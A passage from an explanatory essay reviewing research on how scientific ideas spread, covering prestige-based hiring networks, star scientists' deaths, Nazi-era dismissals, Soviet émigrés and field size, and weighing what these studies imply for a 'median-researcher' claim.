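Starting at a prestigious university helped weak ideas most. Ideas with a high *p* spread widely from almost anywhere, though those from the least prestigious universities were unlikely to reach the whole network. The researchers also accounted for conferences, reading and other contacts by letting each adopting university pass the idea to one random university that its arrows could not reach. These jumps modestly helped ideas from the lowest-ranked universities, but the top universities kept most of their advantage even when jumps were very likely.

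Morgan and colleagues then looked for a single rule that would relate prestige to quality. They divided the universities into ten equal groups by prestige and wrote *d* for the group, with 0.1 for the top tenth, 0.2 for the next and so on. They found that how far an idea spread depended approximately on one quantity:

*p*\* = −*p* / log(1 − *d*)

Two ideas with the same *p*\* should travel about equally far. For the top decile, −log(0.9) is about 0.105, so *p*\* = *p*/0.105. For the fifth decile, −log(0.5) is about 0.693, so *p*\* = *p*/0.693. An idea from the fifth decile therefore needs a transmission probability about 6.6 times as high (0.693/0.105) to match one from the top decile.

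The same calculation gives 2.1 times for the second tenth, 3.4 for the third and 22 for the ninth. For the bottom tenth, log(0) has no finite value, so no idea could be good enough. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the formula also implies that nothing from the fifth tenth can match an idea from the top tenth with a *p* above about 0.15. The formula is only a fit to the simulated results, though, and is probably least accurate at such extremes.

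### What the simulation assumes

The figure of 6.6 refers to how easily an idea passes between departments, which the model treats as the idea's quality. In practice the two can differ greatly. P-hacking spread easily between psychology laboratories because it produced publishable results, while Feynman diagrams spread slowly because they took so long to learn.

The model also assumes that good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that if better ideas tend to come from prestigious universities, quality could explain some of the advantage they attribute to hiring. They think their result may understate the advantage, because people tend to rate an idea more highly when it comes from a famous place. The result could equally overstate the advantage, because the arrows run only from the university that trained someone to the one that hired them. A professor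 at a minor university therefore can't pass an idea back to a former adviser except through a rare chain of other arrows. Real professors keep in touch with their advisers, which would help ideas move up the ranking.

Some comments on the study went beyond its findings. Scientific American's *In Science, Some Ideas Are More Contagious Than Others* quotes Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, who was not involved, saying that people outside the top institutions have good ideas and "we know those ideas are getting lost". The simulation can't show this, because the researchers themselves placed the equally good ideas at lower-ranked institutions. Aaron Clauset, the study's senior author, said more cautiously that there "may be" a number of quite good ideas in the middle of the ranking.

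The study's most important limit as evidence on the median-researcher claim is that it assigns prestige to whole departments and does not model individual researchers. A prestigious department may have more competent staff on average, but much of its advantage in the simulation comes from having more former students elsewhere. If every professor became equally competent, the simulation would give the same results, because the hiring links between departments would not change.

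Because 18 departments trained half the faculty in computer science, even a typical professor may well have trained at an elite department. That professor could be of median competence and still spend a career passing on methods that a few departments chose. In that case, Wentworth would be right that typical researchers do most of the spreading, but a small group would have strongly influenced what they spread.

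## What happens to a field when its leading scientists die, leave or are cut off

Scientists who work with a famous colleague tend to publish more than those who don't, but this correlation doesn't show that the colleague is the reason. Leading scientists choose able collaborators, able students apply to their laboratories, and the whole group may work on a topic that happens to be flourishing.

The sudden death of a leading scientist lets researchers measure how losing her affects her collaborators' output. If a biologist dies of a heart attack at 57, her collaborators are as able as they were the week before, and their topic is as promising. Researchers can compare them with similar scientists whose famous collaborators are still alive. Suppose both groups published ten papers a year before the death, and five years later the bereaved group publishes 8.5 a year and the other group 9.2.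 Ageing and changes in funding would have reduced both groups' output by 0.8 anyway, so the death accounts for the remaining 0.7 of the bereaved group's decline. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the death, which is easier to believe if it had followed the same trend beforehand.

The method is better at measuring the size of an effect than at identifying its cause. A leading scientist's death removes a source of ideas, a powerful supporter and a rival for grants all at once. The median-researcher claim is mainly about the support, so it matters which of these losses changed what other people published.

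### Collaborators of scientists who died suddenly

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly. They chose the 112 from an elite of 10,349, about 5% of the profession, selected for funding, citations, patents or honours. All 112 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded another 136 who met these criteria but whose colleagues could have seen the death coming.

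The average star, the researchers' term for a member of this elite, had published 139 papers and had 47 collaborators on the faculties of American medical schools. The researchers matched nearly every collaborator with a counterpart who had a similar career age, publication record and history of joint work, but whose star was still alive.

After the star's death, the collaborators' output fell by 8.2% relative to their counterparts, with each paper weighted by how often articles in its journal were cited. Some of this fall was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers also fell, by 5.3%. Across 47 collaborators, the 5.3% fall equals the work of about two and a half people, on top of the loss of the star's own work. The effect took three or four years to become clear and did not fade, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

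The researchers tested several other explanations, including that teams had lost a skill they couldn't replace. In that case, recent and frequent collaborators should have suffered most, but they did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the joint work was also long over, since the average pair had last published together nine years before the death.

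The fall was no larger when the star had connections to the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It should have been larger if stars had helped their friends get money. Former trainees, whom a patron might be expected to favour, also did no worse than other collaborators.

Output fell by about 17% among the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the rest. The fall was also larger when the star's work was heavily cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. The differences by topic overlap and by citations are both of borderline statistical significance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas, but acknowledge that they could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors.

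### Planck's principle and the acceptance of Darwinism

A star scientist's death might still benefit people who had never worked with them. The physicist Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, rather than by persuading them. The common saying that science advances one funeral at a time is a short version of this view, which is known as Planck's principle.

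In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. If Planck was right, the younger scientists should have accepted evolution first. The great majority had accepted it by 1869, and among them age had no relation to how quickly they did so. The small minority who had not were almost ten years older on average, which gives Planck some support. But the period from 1859 to 1869 was too short for a new generation to replace the old one, so most of these scientists must have changed their minds.

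Geologists fit the principle even less well. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, sooner than younger geologists had. This may be because scientists with secure reputations have less to lose by backing a controversial theory.

Planck's principle has more support in everyday research. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* traced new ideas through the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on them. But the teams most likely to build on new ideas had a young first author and an experienced last author. In biomedicine the first author usually does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, so established scientists seem to help try out new ideas as well as resist them.

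None of these studies tested whether a field changes when one of its leaders dies. Even if older scientists are as open-minded as younger ones, a single leader might discourage others from entering the field.

### Outsiders who enter after a death

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for such an effect in a larger sample of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. About half died after a long illness and 41% suddenly, and the main pattern was similar in both groups.

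The difficult step was to decide what counted as a star's field without using citations or collaborations, since a death could change both. The researchers did it as follows:

1. They took each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, and so probably the head of the laboratory.
2. They used the search software of PubMed, a database of medical research, to find other articles with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. These articles formed one subfield.
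3. They looked in the same journal and year for papers by living stars of similar age, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and built comparison subfields from those papers.
4. They removed the star's own papers and counted everyone else's in each subfield, year by year.

One of the stars was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died of cancer in 2003. The software found 72 articles related to his 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. One of the comparison subfields began with a paper on hepatitis C from the same journal and year. In all, 3,076 subfields had lost a star and 31,142 had not. The subfields were small and averaged about 76 related articles by the year of the death.

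In the subfields that lost a star, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers than expected from the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The second change is larger in absolute terms because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, the collaborators' output would fall from 11 papers to about 9, and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total rose by an estimated 5.2%, but this could be due to chance.

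The extra papers were cited unusually often. The table shows the change in the number of papers by people who had never worked with the star, grouped by how each paper's citations compared with those of all other papers from the same year.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
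| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the new papers were on the subfield's central topics, but they drew on different sources. Only papers that cited nothing from the subfield's own literature increased, by about 14%. The newcomers also cited more recent work. But they did not generally overturn what the subfield had believed, and Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that later authors stopped relying on the older papers.

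Most of the growth came from established scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the new generation Planck expected or the star's existing competitors. These scientists' total output did not rise, so they seem to have moved from other topics. The effect came mostly from stars who had died relatively young. It was small and uncertain after the deaths of older stars, so the study gives little support to the argument that elderly scientists should make way.

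An early version of Azoulay and colleagues' paper nevertheless ended its summary by claiming that star scientists "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". The published article is more cautious. It notes that a leader who keeps newcomers out may help a young field settle on shared methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks. The study can't show whether those benefits outweigh the harm of keeping newcomers out, because it covers only the years around the star's death.

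### What keeps outsiders away

Few of the 452 stars held positions that let them keep outsiders away in the easiest way, by rejecting their grant applications and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked for less direct barriers. They split the subfields in half by various measures and compared how much non-collaborators' output had grown in each half.

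| Measure used to divide the subfields | Growth in lower half | Growth in upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's articles\* | 22% | 7% |
| How closely its authors collaborate with each other\* | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators\* | 16% | 9% |
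| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding\* | 19% | 9% |

\*Only subfields of the more heavily cited half of the stars.

Growth was greater where the star had been more eminent, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous rival. It was smaller where the subfield was narrow or close-knit, and where the star's surviving collaborators had more money or more access to journals. These collaborators may have kept protecting the star's approach after the death. The researchers had no records of editorial boards, so they used the number of editorials a collaborator had written as a rough measure of access to journals.

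This evidence is weaker than the evidence that outsiders arrive at all, because deaths are close to random but the features in the table are not. An eminent star's subfield may differ from a less eminent star's in many other ways. The researchers treat the comparisons as correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

Outsiders may also have stayed away because they expected the star to publish first. A well-funded star has a large laboratory, which is likely to publish before a newcomer working on the same problem. After the star's death, the newcomer has a better chance. Among the measures of eminence in the table, funding makes the biggest difference, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits deference or fear of challenging the star. If this explanation is right, the star kept rival ideas out more by publishing a lot than by influencing other people's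 opinions.

In either case, the subfield's typical members remained after the death, and the work still changed. A single person from the top 5% by funding, citations and honours can apparently affect which approaches enter a small area of research. This is some evidence against the median-researcher claim, but the study covered only the academic life sciences, and it did not rank the entrants by competence or follow their ideas outside the subfield. A researcher who moves from one AI company to another takes ideas and reputation along, so the move removes much less from the field than a death does.

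### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts. Göttingen, which had one of the best mathematics departments in the world, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. The government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, not for how well their colleagues or students were doing, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could treat the dismissals as a natural experiment.

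*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) followed doctoral students in mathematics. Those whose departments lost good professors did worse than students elsewhere, both immediately and for the rest of their careers. Waldinger estimated that raising a department's faculty quality by one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the thesis in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

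In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that losing colleagues had no effect on the output of the scientists who stayed behind, even when those colleagues were among the best scientists in Germany. He had expected their output to fall too. His study compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 in departments that had lost members and departments that hadn't.

This suggests that scientists do not learn mainly from colleagues in their own department. The study of sudden deaths in America had a similar result, since collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. That comparison is less clear, because universities may have given extra help to the dead scientist's colleagues. Doctoral students depend more on their own department, since they need someone to suggest a problem, teach them methods and recommend them for jobs. The American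 data also fit this, as younger collaborators suffered most from a star's death and there was no detectable effect on those who had held their degrees for more than 25 years.

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) found that departments that had lost scientists still produced less as a whole for decades, while those damaged by Allied bombing during the Second World War recovered. If the remaining colleagues worked as well as before, the decline must have come from the missing scientists and from the departments' failure to hire or train others as good.

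These results fit the history of Feynman diagrams, which spread mostly through teachers and their students. A leading scientist may have little effect on established colleagues nearby but still determine which skills the next generation learns.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

American mathematics, by contrast, suddenly gained leading researchers when the Soviet Union collapsed. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely in isolation and was strong in certain specialties, such as differential equations. George Borjas and Kirk Doran could therefore compare Americans in those specialties with Americans in specialties where few Soviets had worked.

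*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets published less after the collapse. They were also less likely to write outstanding papers, and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. They should have benefited if new ideas were all that mattered. The Soviet newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so American mathematics as a whole did not grow much.

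Competition for jobs and journal space is the most likely explanation. American universities did not create a new post for every mathematician who arrived, and journals did not double their page counts. An American might have learned a lot from a Soviet expert on differential equations and still lost a job to that expert. In a field with plenty of new posts, the same arrivals might have raised everyone's output.

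Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) then studied the mathematicians who had stayed behind, separating those who had written papers with an émigré from those who had worked in the same specialty or the same place. Mathematicians tended to benefit when rivals in their specialty left, but were hurt by losing a high-quality co-author. Similarly, when a leading American life scientist dies, collaborators publish less and outsiders move into the field.

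### Cut off from foreign research by the First World War

All these events moved or removed people, but their published work remained available. From 1914, by contrast, the First World War made it very hard for scientists in Germany and its allies to get recent journals from Britain, France and their allies, and vice versa. After the war, the victors' scientific organisations boycotted German scientists until the mid-1920s.

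Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger used this break in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). Before the war, some scientists worked in fields where much of the best recent research came from enemy countries, and others in fields where it came from home. Both groups lived through the war, so the three researchers could compare how the two groups' output changed.

Scientists who had relied on research from abroad published fewer papers in leading journals after 1914. They also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

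The researchers also found signs that the very best papers had mattered most. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers by citations lost about twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. The top 3% includes the top 1%, so adding the next 2% of papers seems to have diluted the effect. The most prolific scientists had the largest falls in output in absolute terms.

This strongly supports the Newton hypothesis, and it avoids a weakness of reference lists, which can't show what would have happened if a cited paper had been unavailable. It is weaker evidence about who decides what spreads, because typical researchers may have helped make these papers highly cited by taking up their ideas.

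### Why the results can look contradictory

Leading scientists seem to help their colleagues in some of these studies, harm them in others and make no difference in the rest. Much of the disagreement disappears when we group the results by what each study measured.

| What was measured | Event | People affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Stars' sudden deaths | Their collaborators | 5–8% less work |
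| Output | Dismissals in Germany | Colleagues in the same department | No detectable change |
| Output | Arrival of Soviet mathematicians | Americans in the same specialties | Less work |
| Training | Dismissals in Germany | Doctoral students | Worse careers |
| Access to ideas | First World War | Scientists who relied on foreign research | Fewer leading papers and new terms |
| Direction | Stars' deaths | People who had never worked with the star | 8.6% more papers in the subfield, from newer sources |

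One person can have several of these effects at once. Imagine a biologist who gives her collaborators good problems, trains students well and runs such a strong laboratory that nobody else enters her subfield. When she dies, her collaborators publish less and her students lose their teacher, but outsiders arrive with methods she never used. A study of her collaborators would show a loss to science, although a study of her subfield might show a gain.

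The effects also depend on whether people are competing for something scarce. The American mathematicians lost nothing by reading Soviet work, but some lost their jobs when Soviet mathematicians arrived. After a star scientist died, outsiders could use the star's discoveries without competing with the star's laboratory.

The war may have done so much damage because it cut scientists off from the best papers, even though most of their authors were still working. The deaths did not clearly reduce the output of the stars' subfields, perhaps because scientists could still read the stars' papers.

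## New terms traced through 38 million papers, and the effect of field size

A star scientist's death affects one small subfield, and most ideas spread or fail without such a death. To see what usually happens, researchers have followed thousands of ideas by searching papers for new terms. This method also avoids some faults of citation counts.

### How to find new ideas in the text

Cheng and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles in the Web of Science, a database that covers every academic field. Software picked out about 625,000 words and phrases that seemed to name an idea, such as "social capital". Many terms in a database's earliest articles look new just because the records start there, so the researchers kept only the 56,540 terms that first appeared in 1993 or later. These included "support vector machine" (a method in machine learning), "dark energy"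 and "CRISPR".

For each year of a term's life, they counted the articles that used it in the following year. The average was about 21 articles, but most terms stayed well below that and one reached 4,703.

Some of these terms, such as "YouTube", "Harry Potter" and "Hurricane Katrina", aren't scientific ideas in the usual sense. Cheng and colleagues argue that such names gather scholarly meaning as people write about them. But researchers took them up because of events outside science, so we learn little from their spread about whether researchers follow the leaders of their field.

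### Prominent authors matter less than consistent use

Cheng and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor when the other measured factors stay the same. Their regression has the form

expected articles next year = *e*^(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a factor measured in standard deviations, and each *b* is its estimated coefficient. Raising a factor by one standard deviation multiplies the expected number of articles by *e*ᵇ. For the prominence of a term's authors, *b* is 0.053, so the multiplier is 1.05, or 5% more articles. The regression also includes a separate starting level for each term and controls for its age, its fields and the journals that published it.

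The table shows the six main factors. The last column applies each percentage to a term that would otherwise appear in 20 articles.

| Factor, one standard deviation higher | Change in articles next year | Articles instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The term's authors are prominent | +5% | 21 |
| The same authors keep using the term | +2% | 20 |
| The term's authors have worked with each other | −15% | 17 |
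| The term appears alongside prominent terms | +15% | 23 |
| The term fits an existing research tradition | +25% | 25 |
| The term appears with the same other terms as a year earlier | +53% | 31 |

The third row means that terms did better when they reached people who had not worked together. In this study, a term fits a research tradition if the other terms in the abstracts that use it usually belong together.

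"Prominent" describes an author's position in the network of co-authors over the previous ten years. Authors score highly if they have written with many people who have many co-authors. The head of a large laboratory can score highly without being especially competent, and a brilliant mathematician who works alone will score near the bottom.

The 5% effect is small even for the most prominent authors. The highest score in the data is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to only 18% more articles.

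### Why these figures don't settle who decides

This result supports the median-researcher claim less than it first appears to. If a field's leaders chose which ideas spread, we might expect the prominence of a term's users to matter more than how neatly the term fits existing work. But prominence is averaged over everyone who used the term that year, which can hide a single influential person. If Freeman Dyson and 200 students had all used Feynman diagrams in one year, the average would have been close to the students' level, even though many of them had learned the diagrams because of Dyson.

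A term's success can also produce some of the patterns in the table. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for what genes do. The first article to use the term, in 1999, had 11 authors, so all of its users had worked together. By 2016, 6,154 authors had used it in 907 articles, far too many people to have all worked with one another. The collaboration score fell from 1 to 0.0009, largely because the term had already spread.

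The 53% for consistent use has a similar problem. A term that appears in three articles a year will appear alongside different terms each year by chance, while for a term that appears in 900, these differences average out. A term that nobody used in the previous year automatically scores zero. The researchers measured each factor a year before the outcome, but popular terms tend to stay popular, and the regression does not control for how many articles already used the term. The 53% therefore probably overestimates the effect of using a new term more consistently.

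Prominence mattered more late in a term's life than early, which is another reason to doubt the influence of leaders. An endorsement from a well-connected researcher should matter most while an idea is new and few people have heard of it. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a given percentage amounts to more articles when a term is already common, but the data contain no sign that prominent authors gave new terms a strong start.

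### Large fields and their most-cited papers

If researchers prefer ideas that fit what they already know, new ideas may have particular trouble in fields with a lot to read. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

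| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking stayed the same. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors mostly cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it has replaced that work.

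In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 44% to about 20%. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept getting as many citations each year, while the yearly citations of papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year, a rate that halves them in under four years.

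Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. One is that readers and reviewers have too many papers to judge each on its merits, so they judge new work by its relation to papers they already know. Authors then learn to present their work as an extension of famous papers and to avoid ideas that are hard to present that way. The other is that new ideas interfere with each other. People have time to notice a promising idea and pass it on if one appears every few years, but when a hundred appear at once, each may win over a small group and spread no further.

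The figures can't establish either mechanism, because fields also get older as they grow. A young field may simply try many approaches until it finds a good one. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans therefore compared each field with itself at different sizes and adjusted for the passage of time. After this adjustment, a tenfold increase in papers raised the top-50 correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In the table, a tenfold increase goes with a rise of about 0.25, so more than half of that rise seems to come from age or other differences between fields.

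There may be other causes. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* finds that biologists neglect promising human genes they already have the technology to study. It lists several possible reasons besides the number of papers, including the supply of laboratory materials, grants and the career prospects of junior researchers.

### Overloaded readers or the established top

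In Chu and Evans's first mechanism, readers decide what spreads, but they favour papers that are already at the top. The researchers who wrote those papers don't have to do anything to keep them there, and may have moved to other subjects or died. A fixed list of top papers is therefore different from an elite of living researchers who choose the field's direction.

The physicist Steve Hsu blamed typical researchers in his blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021). He argued that new theories struggle in large fields "dominated by mediocre talents", where careers depend more on social dynamics than on insight. He made an exception for tools that give clear results and that a small laboratory can easily check for itself, such as CRISPR and deep learning.

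Chu and Evans's own evidence fits poorly with Hsu's explanation. They followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that when the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers. The field's current size mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author first published. Researchers who trained when the field was smaller, and who might have kept the habit of reading widely, also turned to famous papers as it grew.

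Experience is not the same as competence, so the ablest researchers may still read differently from typical ones. But even a very able researcher needs a shortcut when there are 100,000 new papers to choose from. If able and typical researchers use the same shortcut, it matters less which group decides what spreads.

A new paper that reaches the top in a large field in under a year can't have risen gradually as readers found it in other people's reference lists. Many people must have heard of it almost at once, perhaps because it had a famous author, appeared in a leading journal or reported a striking result. Chu and Evans did not test which of these matters. If it is usually the famous author, large fields give their best-known members more influence over new ideas, as well as protecting old ones.

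Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the study, so we would expect its list of top papers to be fairly stable. However, Chu and Evans show AI only as one of ten lines on their charts, and the detailed citation shares they report are for electrical engineering. Their article also appeared before ChatGPT was released in 2022, so it doesn't cover how AI research changed afterwards. If the number of AI papers had then tripled, the estimate that compares each field with itself would imply that the correlation rose by only about 0.04. Growth alone would make the field slightly more rigid, and a strong enough result could easily outweigh that effect.

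### What a glance at an abstract can do

If overloaded readers are the problem, drawing their attention to a new paper should make a difference. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, tested this with about 551,000 invitations to review papers, sent by one medical journal between 2012 and 2022. People who accept an invitation are usually interested in the topic already, so the researchers ignored them and compared two groups who did no reviewing:

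- About 247,000 invitees clicked a link to decline, so they had probably seen the title, abstract and authors' names.
- About 204,000 never responded, so they had probably not looked.

Before the invitation, both groups cited the paper's corresponding author equally often. Afterwards, those who had clicked cited that author about 14% more, or 12% more after adjusting for earlier contact with the author and the invitee's own record. The 14% amounts to one extra citation a year for about every 480 people, but journals send millions of invitations.

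The people who never responded might have differed in other ways. Some may have retired or left research, and so cited everyone less. Wang and colleagues partly address this by showing that the author's work also made up a larger share of the references in papers by those who did respond.

They also used the day of the week as a natural experiment, because invitees respond less to emails sent at weekends and the day of sending should have nothing to do with their research interests. The estimated effect was much larger, at 0.02 to 0.03 extra citations a year, which would mean that seeing the invitation more than doubled citations to the author. The 12–14% estimate is easier to believe, because doubling seems too much for a glance at an abstract, and editors who work at weekends may handle different papers or invite different people.

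Even the smaller figure suggests that researchers overlook work they would have used if they had noticed it. But the invitees may have remembered the author's name rather than the idea, and the study did not test whether famous names had a larger effect. Editors also chose whom to invite, so they have some influence over which ideas get noticed.

### Whose ideas nearby researchers take up

Most researchers hear about new work through people they know. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that new discoveries tend to combine information that was already close together in the scientific literature, and suggests that scientists use nearby facts as a shortcut.

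Cheng and Weinberg (2021), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, measured how much personal networks matter in the spread of 3,427 of the most successful new biomedical terms from 1980 to 2008. For each term, they counted the steps in the co-author network between the people who introduced it and other American researchers who had worked on related topics. A former co-author of someone who introduced the term is one step away, and the former co-author's other co-authors are two steps away. They counted a researcher as adopting the term only if the researcher used it within five years in a paper not co-written with anyone who had introduced it.

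Only about one potential user in a thousand adopted a given term. The originator's former co-authors were much more likely to adopt it than anyone else, and the rate fell sharply with each further step through the co-authorship network. Most adopters were still strangers to the originator, at a moderate distance in the network, because that group was so much larger.

Terms introduced by mostly male teams had a 25% higher adoption rate than terms from mostly female teams. Potential users were further from the women in the network than from the men, and men one or two steps from a woman were less likely to adopt her ideas.

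Women's ideas might have been less useful to those researchers, so Cheng and Weinberg compared how different researchers responded to the same idea. Most terms came from teams, and one researcher might be closest to a woman on the team while another was closest to a man. At short distances, men were still less likely to adopt an idea if their closest contact on the team was a woman, even after controlling for how readily each researcher adopted ideas in general. At longer distances, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Cheng and Weinberg found similar gaps for members of under-represented racial and ethnic groups.

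This makes it unlikely that researchers adopt ideas purely on merit, but it doesn't show that they simply follow prominent colleagues. When Cheng and Weinberg added a measure of the closest contact's prominence, based on papers in leading journals, they found some sign that prominence helped, but the estimates were imprecise. The gap between men's and women's ideas remained after they added this measure.

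### New biomedical concepts travel less far

Even a popular idea may stay within its own field. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) measured how far new biomedical concepts travelled. They identified new concepts by looking for terms from a standard medical vocabulary that had never appeared in an earlier abstract. For each concept introduced between 1980 and 2009, they compared the papers that used it in its first year with those that used it over ten years. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for abstracts with similar meanings, and measured the distance between the lists.

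After adjusting for subject and the number of papers that used each concept, concepts introduced in 2009 travelled about half a standard deviation less far than those introduced in 1980. Biomedical papers might also have become more alike, which would shorten every distance. To test this, the researchers ran a simulation using papers from the same years and subjects as the real adopters. In the simulation, distances grew slightly over time.

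Berkes and Gaetani attribute the decline to specialisation. As knowledge builds up, scientists need more technical language to be precise, which makes their work harder for outsiders to understand. In the data, more specialised authors explained their concepts in rarer words, and concepts explained in common words spread further. Authors may also write more simply when an idea already has obvious uses elsewhere, so plain language is not necessarily the reason these concepts spread.

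The decline is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that terms do well when they fit a research tradition. They counted how many articles used a term, and a term can appear in thousands of articles within one specialty. But if outsiders can't follow an idea well enough to judge it, only a small group of specialists decides whether it spreads. The typical member of that group may then have a lot of influence, even though the typical biomedical researcher has none.

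### A model of learning and discovery

A larger field also has more results for each member to learn. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of *N* researchers, each with a whole-number level of knowledge. At random moments, once per unit of time on average, each researcher either innovates and moves up one level, or assimilates and copies the level of someone more advanced.

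In one version, everybody knows who is furthest ahead. Those at the front innovate and everyone else copies them. Suppose one person has just reached a new level. Each time someone behind acts, that person joins the front, until somebody at the front acts and moves up again. When *n* people are at the front, the chance that the next person to act is one of them is *n*/*N*. The front advances after about √(π*N*/2) actions on average, and since the community performs *N* actions per unit of time, its speed is

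*v* ≈ √(2*N*/π)

A community of 100 researchers advances about 8 levels per unit of time and one of 10,000 advances about 80, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Researchers in the larger community also spend more of their time catching up. About 8% of all actions are innovations in the smaller community, but only 0.8% in the larger one.

In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead. Each researcher innovates with a fixed probability and otherwise copies a randomly chosen colleague if that colleague knows more. Progress then has an upper limit, however large the community grows. Under Nunn and colleagues' formulas, the best probability of innovating is about 95% for two researchers and about 72% for a very large community.

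Nunn and colleagues cite Chu and Evans as evidence of the same slowdown, although Chu and Evans measured citations, which are only indirectly related to progress. The model by Nunn and colleagues is more useful for understanding who leads. All its researchers are equally able, but in the first version a few people at the front make every advance because they happened to act at the right moment, and everyone else copies them. A field can therefore depend heavily on its current leaders even if they are no more competent than anyone else.

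The model also makes copying look safer than it is. In it, each level of knowledge is better than the one below, and researchers can always recognise a higher level when they see it. Louis and Dubova's artificial scientists had no such guarantee and often copied theories that only looked successful. Nunn and colleagues' faster community, in which everybody follows the leaders, would be a good guide to a field where researchers can easily judge results, but not to one like psychology before its replication crisis.

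## How neural networks took over AI research after 2012

In 2012, most specialists in image recognition thought neural networks were outdated. By 2014, nearly every team in the field's best-known competition used them. The case shows how fast a field can change direction when its members can easily judge a result.

### A method that leading conferences refused

Neural networks were already decades old by 2012. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to an error and adjusts those numbers to reduce it. Three years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. Banks and postal services then began using such networks.

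*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how the method then fell out of favour. A rival introduced in 1992, the support vector machine, worked very well on small datasets and came with a mathematical guarantee that neural networks lacked. Training either kind of program is like walking downhill in search of the lowest point, where the error is smallest. A support vector machine's landscape is convex, meaning it has a single valley, so the program always finds the bottom. A neural network's landscape has many valleys, and the program may stop in a shallow one. Reviewers objected to this for years.

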